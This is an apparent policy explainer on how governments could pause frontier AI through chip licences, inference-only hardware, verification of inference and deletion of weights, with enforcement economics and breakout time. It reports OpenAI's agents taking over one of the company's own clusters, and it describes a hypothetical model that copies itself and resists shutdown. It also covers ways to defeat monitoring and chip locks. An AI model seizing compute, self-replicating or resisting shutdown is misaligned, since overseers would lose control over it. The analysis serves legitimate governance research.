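Licences would also help against smuggling. American authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators pieced together such cases months or years later from shipping and payment records, without any data from the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that an authority could refuse to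 renew a diverted chip's licence. Another version of licensing would disable any chip whose location the authority couldn't verify.

A connection limit targets training more directly. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips in training have to share their results before each new step. One proposal would limit traffic outside an approved group of chips, called a pod, to less than 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, the 320-gigabyte exchange for a model with 160 billion weights would take at least 320 seconds. If each step's calculations took 10 seconds, the chips would be idle 97 per cent of the time.

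But some distributed training methods exchange results only about once every 500 steps. On the same figures, the chips would be busy 94 per cent of the time, although training would be less efficient and each pod would need enough memory to train the whole model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative study of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting other legitimate computing.

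The closest precedent is Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for China, with links to other chips that carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800's limit was 400 times looser than the proposed one, so DeepSeek's training run is evidence only against mild limits.

An owner can defeat remote shut-off, though it sounds simpler, by disconnecting the chip before the command arrives. To work against an unwilling owner, shut-off has to operate like a licence, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving authorisation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic because it would disrupt other work on the same system. It favours slowing chips only when necessary, through controls that the model running on them can't reach. Such controls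 would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own clusters.

### How an inference-only chip would work

In a working paper of October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year "hardwired pause", in which most of the world's AI chips would eventually be unable to train new frontier models. Governments would halt production of training-capable chips, and factories would instead make inference-only chips, which would gradually replace the old ones. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so. Three of the researchers, University of California, Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argue in the op-ed *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause is feasible and probably sustainable, but they leave it to policymakers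 to decide whether to have one.

Training and inference start with the same calculation. The chip multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer by layer, and produces a prediction. Inference ends there. In training, the chips go on to do four more things:

1. They compare the prediction with the right answer.
2. They work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error.
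3. They exchange these corrections with one another.
4. They change the weights and start again.

Working backwards takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction. Training also needs more memory, because the chips have to store the corrections and a record of earlier ones. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, compared with two or fewer for inference. A model with 160 billion weights would fill the memory of 32 H100s during training and four during inference.

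Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. But inference and the backward calculations in training are both mostly multiplications, so a designer can't remove the multiplying circuits to prevent training without also preventing inference. The chip instead has to prevent users from changing the weights or running training programs.

The most secure way is to make the weights part of the circuit. Taalas, a Toronto company, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Running a substantially different model requires a new chip. The chipmaker AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Taalas says its chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second, but nobody had published independent tests when *Hardwired* described the chip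 soon after its launch.

This approach may be harder to apply to frontier models. Taalas's chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that standard lithography can print in one piece, and holds only 8 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips, unless Taalas could pack the weights more densely.

A more flexible inference-only chip would accept any approved model. The authority would test a model, calculate a short fingerprint of its weights and sign that fingerprint. Before loading a model, the chip would recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so a model in training would need fresh approval after every step. The chip would also have to restrict which programs it ran, or a user could disguise new weights as ordinary input.

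Inference chips already on the market don't necessarily prevent their owners from using them for training. Google has one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for inference, the TPU 8i, according to 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026). The TPU 8i is designed to answer faster, which is a different goal from preventing training. A treaty that defined inference-only chips by their advertised purpose could leave large amounts of training capacity on the market.

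### Replacing the chips that already exist

Governments would have to supervise training-capable chips until enough replacements were ready. Fithian told Nautilus that they would need to find and register the vast majority of these chips, and he expects they could find them through sales and tax records. Governments would also need to verify that registered chips weren't being used for training. He acknowledged that the tools for verifying this are still in development.

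One of these tools, a sensor that measures the current a chip draws, has done well in early tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that the sensor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings or require several alarms before investigating. An owner could defeat the sensor by training while inspectors recorded what normal work looked like.

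So many chips exist that even a small gap in the register would be serious. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If governments retired 99 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, the remaining 202,000 would be enough for about two such runs at once, assuming the chips were comparable and an owner could gather them. The op-ed accepts that a pause might not last unless the census is comprehensive enough.

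Replacing twenty million chips would be expensive too, at about $630 billion using the 2025 price of an H100. The extra cost of the pause would be lower than that, because owners would eventually have to replace worn-out chips anyway and inference-only versions might be cheaper. But a treaty that retired chips early would have to specify who pays.

Manufacturing would also take time. *AI baked into silicon* reports that Taalas can adapt its chip to a new model in about two months by changing two of roughly 100 metal layers. That timeline applies only once the basic design works and a factory can produce it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and longer still to displace older AI chips.

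If capability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year chip redesign. Governments would therefore have to order the new chips well before they expected a model to cross the threshold, or halt training under existing controls until the chips were ready.

### Could the pause last ten years?

Fithian's op-ed, which Mint published in English, claims that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. It bases this on the scale of frontier training and the small number of companies that supply chipmaking equipment. To go significantly beyond Astra, anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while convincing everyone else that the chips were being used for inference. Fithian adds that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which may reassure the US but gives China more reason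 to worry about American cheating.

Suppose Astra's training run took 100,000 chips five months, and a secret developer has 10,000 similar chips. The developer could repeat the run in five months once training became ten times as efficient.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Wait if no hidden chips fail | Wait if a fifth fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8.8 years | More than 50 years |
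| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.6 years |

Every wait would double for a model that needed ten times Astra's compute. If chips failed and efficiency doubled each year, the wait would be just under ten years. If efficiency instead tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues take from past progress, the wait would be a little over five. The decade claim is therefore plausible if the pause slows research on training methods and old chips wear out quickly, but not if efficiency keeps improving at its past rate.

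Research would probably slow, since testing a new method at scale requires chips that can train models. But approved models running on inference-only chips could keep working on training methods, and researchers with a few old chips could test the results on small models. Holliday says recursive self-improvement through training new models wouldn't be feasible on inference-only chips. That is right as long as the hardware works as intended, but someone could later use the methods developed with those chips on hidden hardware.

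A hardwired pause avoids one weakness of pauses that let countries keep adding training-capable chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that as compute grows, a country that breaks such a pause can reach the frozen frontier faster, even if its models are no more capable than before. If compute doubled every year, a run that took 160 days at the start of a five-year pause would take only five days at the end, leaving the other country far less time to notice and respond. Under a hardwired pause, this time would grow as countries retired their old chips, unless efficiency gains outpaced the retirements.

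### Reinforcement learning and tampering

Reinforcement learning is harder to block than pretraining, because permitted chips might be able to generate the model's attempts at tasks, leaving only the weight updates to training-capable chips. If a secret project needed 10,000 chips and 80 per cent of the work was generating attempts, it could use permitted chips for that part and would need only 2,000 training-capable chips, few enough that satellites might not detect them.

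A restriction to approved weights makes this harder, because the permitted chips can't run the updated model. The chips can still generate attempts with the original model, but these become less useful as the hidden version changes. The developer could also select the best answers and train a different model on them. The op-ed doesn't discuss reinforcement learning, but its argument about scale still applies to a huge reinforcement learning run. It applies less to a modest run that adds a particular dangerous skill.

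Even an etched model can be adjusted. Taalas's chip accepts LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on a few older chips and then use it on many permitted ones. Researchers have also fine-tuned models without backward calculations, by making small random changes and keeping those that improve the answers. This method is inefficient, and on an etched chip it could change only the adapter. A regulator could require manufacturers to leave out adapter support, but customers would then lose a cheap way to correct the model's faults.

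The history of graphics cards suggests that restrictions in software or firmware may not last. In February 2021 Nvidia released a card that detected cryptocurrency mining and halved its speed. The following month, it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that fully unlocked most of the affected cards. Nvidia was trying to keep cards available for gamers, though, so it had less reason to invest in security than governments enforcing a treaty would.

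Physical locks would take more work to defeat, because an attacker might have to open each chip. If that took one engineer a day, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 40 engineer-years. A company would struggle to hide that much work, but a state could easily staff it. An etched chip is safer because it has no circuits for rewriting the main weights, so breaking a lock wouldn't let anyone change them.

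### The cost to other research

Researchers also use training-capable chips for weather forecasting, medical imaging and the study of proteins. Some of this work requires training specialised models, and some requires calculations that a chip with one language model etched into it could not run. A ban on training-capable chips might also cover graphics cards for gamers. The $300 million smuggling indictment in California already includes two types of these cards. If the ban exempted them, manufacturers could make them better at training AI models.

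The hardwired pause proposal includes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. This would protect some important research, but scientists would have to compete for time and explain their plans in advance. The host country would also be tempted to seize the preserve. A seized site with 5,000 chips would need more than eight years to repeat Astra's training by the methods OpenAI used, while one with 100,000 chips would need about five months. Several small preserves in different countries would therefore be safer, though less useful for the largest scientific models.

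*we need a hardware moratorium now* argues that governments should stop chip production soon because stopping is getting exponentially harder, both economically and politically. Each year of delay adds to the stock of old chips, but an immediate halt would come before replacements were available, so hospitals and laboratories that need more computing capacity would have to wait or take it from other users.

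### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls licence renewals can switch off other people's computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches. If the United States controlled the licences, China would actually face the kind of danger it suspected.

The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* describes a report that suggests distributing a "start switch" for training among several parties. The same approach could work for licences and model approvals. If any three of five bodies could approve a model, no government could approve or block one alone. But three allied governments could outvote the other two, so the United States and China would probably each demand a veto.

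The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the countries disagree. If licences expire without both signatures, either country can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Permanent approvals would prevent this, but then neither country could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. A compromise would let existing models run by default and require both signatures for new ones. A stolen signing key would still be a serious problem, because chips would accept any model the thief signed.

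Etched chips need no approval key after they leave the factory. Officials would instead exert control by deciding which models the factory may etch. Mistakes would be harder to correct, because an unsafe model would remain in use until someone replaced the chips. According to the op-ed, the chosen developers could also become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their market power.

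### When to start, what to approve and when to stop

An authority would still have to decide which models the hardware should allow. It would have to run capability tests, all of which have weaknesses, on each candidate and decide how much uncertainty to accept. It would also have to decide whether to approve the best existing models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which would be useful to millions of people but which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, authorities would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters.

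Ending the pause would also require a long lead time. If factories needed two years to resume making training-capable chips, officials would have to order production two years before they wanted training to restart. During that time, either country could break the pause early by training on the new chips, so inspectors would have to return to monitoring how chips were used.

Officials would also have to control how quickly developers caught up after the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose compute keeps growing during a 12-month pause, so it advances faster when it resumes. In its example, an early pause adds 0.0282 to accumulated risk while the laboratory waits but removes 0.201 later. Pauses that start after month 12.8 increase the total risk there. A hardwired pause would leave fewer chips ready for a training boom, but developers would still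 have ten years of new ideas to apply to those chips. The authority could restart with a low limit on training runs and raise it as evaluators tested each new model, but the evaluators would again need access to the developers' work.

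## What can a pause achieve once a dangerous model exists?

Limits on training have no effect on a model that already exists. Barnett argues that stopping people from running such a model is far harder than limiting training, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Developers make many copies of the weights during ordinary training, and nobody has a way to prove to others that every copy is gone. A pause that starts after the model exists therefore has to control inference on every cluster able to run it, for as long as a copy might survive.

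Barnett's institute, MIRI, concludes in its *Summary* (2026) that the only path that avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. Barnett's workshop paper reports no new experiments, so its case rests on its reasoning and the work it cites.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, as those that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He wrote in August 2026 that existing models were not in this class. A few weeks later OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and in November METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither finding amounts to catastrophic danger, but some models already in use might meet Barnett's broad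 definition. If they do, a pause ordered today would have to control inference from the start.

### Why running a model is harder to control than training it

Inspectors can show that a data centre has kept to a training ban if it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this is difficult to show for training with most methods, and much harder for inference.

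Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work done by the 60,000 chips at Kestrel, the fictional developer. The other 1 per cent comes to 432,000 chip-hours a month. A training run that needs 50,000 chips for 90 days would take 250 months at that pace, so Kestrel can't be hiding one. But if each copy of its finished model runs on eight chips, the same unaccounted-for hours could run 75 copies all month. To rule out a single copy, the inspectors would have to account for all but 0.013 per cent of the chip-hours.

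Copies could also run elsewhere, since the MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared, and these have just enough memory for the largest open models. The draft's slow cables wouldn't prevent this, because they still allow ordinary inference. Chips that accept only approved models would help, but only after they had replaced most older chips.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

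During training, a developer runs many copies of the model at once on different chips and regularly saves versions called checkpoints. If Kestrel saved one every six hours, a 90-day run would produce 360. A terabyte of weights fits on a drive the size of a phone, and Kestrel could send it over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes.

Tamper-proof logs would make secret copying harder but wouldn't rule it out. Barnett points to side-channel attacks, in which someone works out the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use. A developer could do this to its own chips far more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

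When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare the uranium it declared with records of what its enrichment plant had produced. Inspectors could not check for undeclared copies of an AI model this way, because copying a model uses up no material they could measure.

*ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic method for a company to show that it has altered a model to forget certain data, and that later answers come from the altered version. The method guarantees "verifiable use" but does not cover physical deletion of the old weights, so a company could prove that every answer its customers receive comes from the altered model while it runs the old one on other chips.

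Ordering deletion is still worthwhile. If Kestrel complies, only people who had already copied the model can still use it, which should greatly reduce the number who can misuse it. But this doesn't reassure a rival government, which can't tell whether Kestrel really deleted the model.

### What an order could stop in four situations

| Where the model is | What an order could stop | Evidence of compliance | What would stay uncertain |
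|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | The rest of the run | Chip counts, power readings, scheduler records | Who holds the checkpoints |
| Finished but secret | Copying and any use, once officials know of it | Storage logs, monitoring of the developer's inference | Copies made before officials learned of it |
| In use inside the company | Named uses, such as research on the next model | Job records, repeat runs, evaluators on site | Small jobs under false labels |
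| Released or stolen | New downloads, hosting by cloud companies | Checks on those companies | Nearly all private use |

A pause order achieves the most during training, before any checkpoint is dangerous. Kestrel's regulator was already too late, because the unfinished model could break into hospital networks. Stopping the run would keep the model from improving but leave a dangerous checkpoint in storage. The regulator would have good evidence that training had stopped but much weaker evidence that nobody was using the checkpoint.

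Officials can't act on a model they don't know exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, so much of their research could become automated without outsiders noticing. Barnett thinks that once officials learn of a dangerous model, they should at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for attempts to move the weights. He adds that this may not be enough, because someone could have taken a copy before monitoring began.

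If the company already uses the model, the pause order can target particular uses. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, companies and data-centre operators prepare ways to pause specific AI research jobs. They also suggest running some of these systems on networks with no outside connection. Their co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people at two of the companies concerned accept that governments should consider such controls.

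Even if a model's weights stay secure, selling access to it also lets rivals copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Senior American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this for its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*, though nobody knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation. Shutting down the original model wouldn't affect a copy made this way.

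Releasing a model's weights removes most of the remaining control over its use. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. A company can ban a customer who asks for help with a weapon only if the customer uses the model through the company rather than running it at home. A government could order websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop hosting them, but this would inconvenience law-abiding users most.

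It would also take tools from defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, safeguards on closed models blocked its work, so it used open-weight ones. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument that month in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The argument is good for models that are moderately useful to attackers, but weaker for biological weapons, where a defender with the same model still needs months to make and distribute a vaccine.

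A dangerous model could become publicly available even if the first company to build one never releases it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that gap holds, an order against one developer would gain about four months before somebody else published the weights of a similarly capable model, unless the pause also covered the developers that were behind.

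Authorities may have slightly more options if a model's weights are stolen. Barnett thinks they might stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group has them, although they could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

The worst case is a model that can rent computers, copy itself to them and resist shutdown. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down such a model while it stays in data centres. Investigators could trace its internet addresses, and cloud companies and banks could require customers to prove they are human. If the model has spread to personal computers, the remaining ideas include cutting off parts of the power grid and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Barnett notes that pulses could fail because some data centres are shielded.

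### Why a model that can do AI research is hardest to contain

A government could perfectly enforce a ban on large training runs and still lose control because of such a model. Suppose Kestrel's model can do the work of a good AI researcher, and a secret team runs a copy on a few chips. The team asks it for training methods that need less compute and tests the best ones on small models. Each success lowers the compute needed for the next dangerous model, until the team can train that model on unregistered chips without ever exceeding a limit on training compute.

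This route depends on whether small experiments are enough. They were for about half of the 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Barnett (2025) catalogued in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He found that nine needed almost no training compute, in many cases because they did the same calculation more efficiently. But he counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at scale. The compute used to develop the other 27 also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, a typical one of these would take around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

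Many improvements may also help only large models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both save more compute as models grow, so a team with a small cluster would gain less from them than the usual yearly averages imply. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues instead that some advances work at any scale, and that researchers could keep finding them even if the world's supply of compute stopped growing.

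Economists ask whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that it can in the baseline model, but not in a second model built around experiments at the frontier. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say more data are needed to settle the question.

The second result is less reassuring during a pause than it looks, because it applies to a company trying to improve the largest models, which may need larger experiments as its models grow. A secret team that wants a dangerous model small enough for its own cluster can test methods at the size it intends to use. No one knows whether any method could shrink a dangerous model that far, so Barnett's warning about research by inference alone is plausible but unproven.

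### Could locked storage and monitored inference be enough?

Once a dangerous model exists, a pause can do more against harms that grow with the amount of use than against those that don't. If eight chips can run 50 research agents at once, all of Kestrel's chips could run 375,000, while the 1 per cent of chip-hours that inspectors can't explain could run 3,750. Monitoring would then cut the automated workforce by 99 per cent, which could slow research a great deal. But a model that can design a pathogen may need to give only one good answer to cause harm, so 99 per cent coverage offers little protection.

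Kestrel could encrypt the official copy and split the key with the regulator, so that neither could open it alone. This would stop casual misuse and make theft harder. Barnett and colleagues judge that securing weights will take significant effort. A stolen copy would be much less useful if the model could run only on particular hardware, but they judge that such models still lack working prototypes.

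Inspectors would then have to check that the company's other chips run only permitted models. The company could sign a receipt for every answer, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a receipt is a statement by the party suspected of cheating. A cryptographic proof requires less trust but is slow to produce. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the fastest known system takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as an ordinary system takes to process the same prompt. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes, and frontier models are much larger.

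Inspectors could check declared jobs more cheaply by repeating a sample of them. AI chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a cheat could blame these differences for a mismatched result or use them to hide extra work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that reproduces the chips' rounding exactly on an ordinary processor, so rounding could no longer explain a mismatch. Inspectors would still need a large sample. If one in 7,500 of Kestrel's declared jobs were false, about the share that one hidden copy would take up, they would have to repeat about 22,500 jobs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one.

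Sampling also misses undeclared jobs, so inspectors can show that a chip did no forbidden work only by accounting for everything it did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes designs for this, but finds a substantial gap between the security that cloud companies sell today and the security needed to withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar result for 20 ways of governing inference. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but he rates none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. He also notes that monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring training runs does.

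*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more optimistic. It finds that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But a promise that nobody will run one particular model is among the hardest to check. Locked storage and monitoring could probably restrain a company whose government has inspectors on site. They would give a rival state much less assurance, especially about copies made before the inspectors arrived.

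### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the option of restraint, and rates how hard it would be to undo each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Someone trains a dangerous model; someone releases one; an autonomous model gets loose; training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI, or heavier use of inference, get round limits on training |
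| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of chip production; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Reversible | Developers defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter or punish breaches |

These ratings are his judgements, and they matter because the developments are linked. He says eight of the other 14 can lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, and that training can lead directly to the model's release. A government that fails to win inspection rights this year can try again next year, but only if nobody has trained such a model in the meantime.

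Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. But this argument could justify a pause at any date, since the absence of warning signs never counts against it. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments that act early, with incomplete information, may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours keeping the option to restrain AI, but raises the concern that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power or unwisely give ground to authoritarian states.

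Barnett proposes preparing now and deciding later whether to halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund monitoring tools, require companies to report capabilities, and start exchanging information with rivals. Most of this would be useful even if no pause ever came. He describes the costs as relatively small but doesn't estimate them. At least one proposal would be unpopular, because it would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and make them rent computing from cloud companies instead.

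Governments can also regulate some of the steps that lead to a point of no return without knowing exactly where that point lies. Publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone, is a single, deliberate act, and so is giving a new model access to a company's research systems. A law could require an independent evaluation before either one. The evaluation might miss a dangerous ability, but it would take place while the developer still controlled the model, and officials who were unsure could ask for more tests.

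## Would companies and states comply?

A developer ordered to halt a run or wait for an evaluation still has to choose whether to obey, and a government that signs a treaty faces the same choice later. Economists describe that choice with a simple formula. A penalty deters someone from breaking a rule when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the expected gain from the breach.

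### When a breach pays

Suppose Kestrel, the fictional developer, is under an order to stop training. Assume that its yearly turnover is $40 billion and that the regulator has an even chance of finding out if it secretly finishes the run. Assume also that finishing would put Kestrel three months ahead of its rivals, and that each month of lead brings $2 billion in extra profit. Kestrel would then gain $6 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size is 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.2 billion, so Kestrel would expect to pay $600 million. It would profit even if the regulator were certain to catch it.

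| Fine as a share of turnover | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.2 billion | No chance is high enough |
| 20% | $8 billion | More than 75% |
| 30% | $12 billion | More than 50% |
| 50% | $20 billion | More than 30% |

These figures are invented, and the real gain could be much larger than a few months' profit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Common Dreams, calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company. If a more capable model raised the value of such a company by 2 per cent, its shareholders would gain $20 billion.

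A regulator can also reduce the gain from cheating. If it barred Kestrel from selling any model trained during the pause, the hidden run would bring in no sales, though Kestrel could still use the model in-house. Prison sentences would matter more to executives than fines, which the company pays.

Fear of the technology should deter companies too. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill its owner along with everyone else. If Kestrel's directors saw a 10 per cent chance that the hidden run would cause a disaster costing them $200 billion, the expected loss of $20 billion would outweigh the gain even without a fine. But if they thought a rival would take the same risk, stopping would reduce that expected loss only a little.

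Company leaders who fear AI may keep building it because they expect others to build it anyway. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Elon Musk's explanation that the race would happen even without him. A pause that binds every developer may therefore need smaller penalties than one that binds only a few.

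### Breakout time

Penalties come after a breach, which may be too late if the violator already has a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and track breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal raised it to about a year by capping Iran's uranium stockpile, its working centrifuges and its level of enrichment. Iran could still have cheated, but other governments would have had months to stop it.

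A pause on AI likewise holds only if breakout time is longer than the time governments need to detect a breach, decide what to do and respond.

In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, one proposal applied this rule to AI. Governments would set the limit on permitted models far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would still need two to three years to reach it. The proposal defines the dangerous level as full recursive self-improvement or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. Governments would aim for three years because the estimate might be badly wrong, and they would still have time to act if the true figure were one year. They would lower the limit if someone leaked a better training method, and could raise it if they allowed each company fewer chips.

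The idea is sound because it ties the limit to what governments can do in time. But existing models may already be too advanced for it to work. The proposal estimates that full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away, so it suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest models. Anyone cheating could still start from open-weight models, which it estimates are six to eight months behind the frontier. At the present pace, destroying the weights would lengthen breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. That reaches the two-year target only if the longer estimates are right, and inspectors couldn't verify that the weights had been destroyed.

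Better training methods would shorten the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to build a prohibited system. If governments began with a breakout time of two or three years and it fell threefold each year, as the compute needed for a given capability has in the past, it would be eight to twelve months after one year.

| Time to detect, decide and respond | A two-year breakout time is enough for | A three-year breakout time is enough for |
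|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 3 months | 23 months | 27 months |

Responding faster helps more than adding breakout time. Cutting the response time from 12 months to three makes the two-year margin last 15 months longer, while adding a third year of breakout time gains only four months. The table assumes that compute is the main obstacle to cheating and that research continues at its old pace. The proposal would ban research on efficiency, and if the ban worked, every figure in the table would be longer.

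A government could also break a pause openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. A million H100s could train the dangerous model in the earlier example, which required 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 15 days. Engineers might first need some weeks to restore the fast cables between chips. Other governments would know at once, but they would have only weeks to agree on a response and carry it out.

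Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their draft treaty may leave breakout time too short. If countries instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing models. They are optimistic that good verification and political will would be enough, but that might not reassure a country that distrusts its rival.

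### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei wrote in November that America's leading developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore use up half of a three-month lead. Its rivals didn't wait, and according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

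Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This may work for a practice that takes little effort, such as publishing a risk report. A company that stops training for six months loses far more, and the staff it attracts by stopping may not make up for the loss.

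An agreement to slow down together would spread the cost, but it could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement in one of two ways:

- If the court saw a bare agreement to restrict output, the agreement would be illegal in itself, and the companies' safety reasons would probably not save it.
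- If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

Joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would not pause AI development, though the firm notes that a court would view it much more favorably than a collective promise to slow down.

The Supreme Court has rejected a similar safety argument. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court replied that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because the engineers were protecting their fees, but few executives would want to test that argument in court. The act carries prison sentences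 of up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may prevent even lawful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together on safety could draw antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic asked regulators what they would permit. Holland & Knight says an existing statute for joint research offers only partial protection.

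An external pause largely avoids this antitrust problem, because when a regulator orders every company to stop, each obeys the law and none needs a promise from its competitors. Companies are also generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, because antitrust law protects joint petitions to government. A legal order would also help a chief executive whose shareholders complain about a costly pause.

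### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A law that binds only American developers leaves Chinese ones free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

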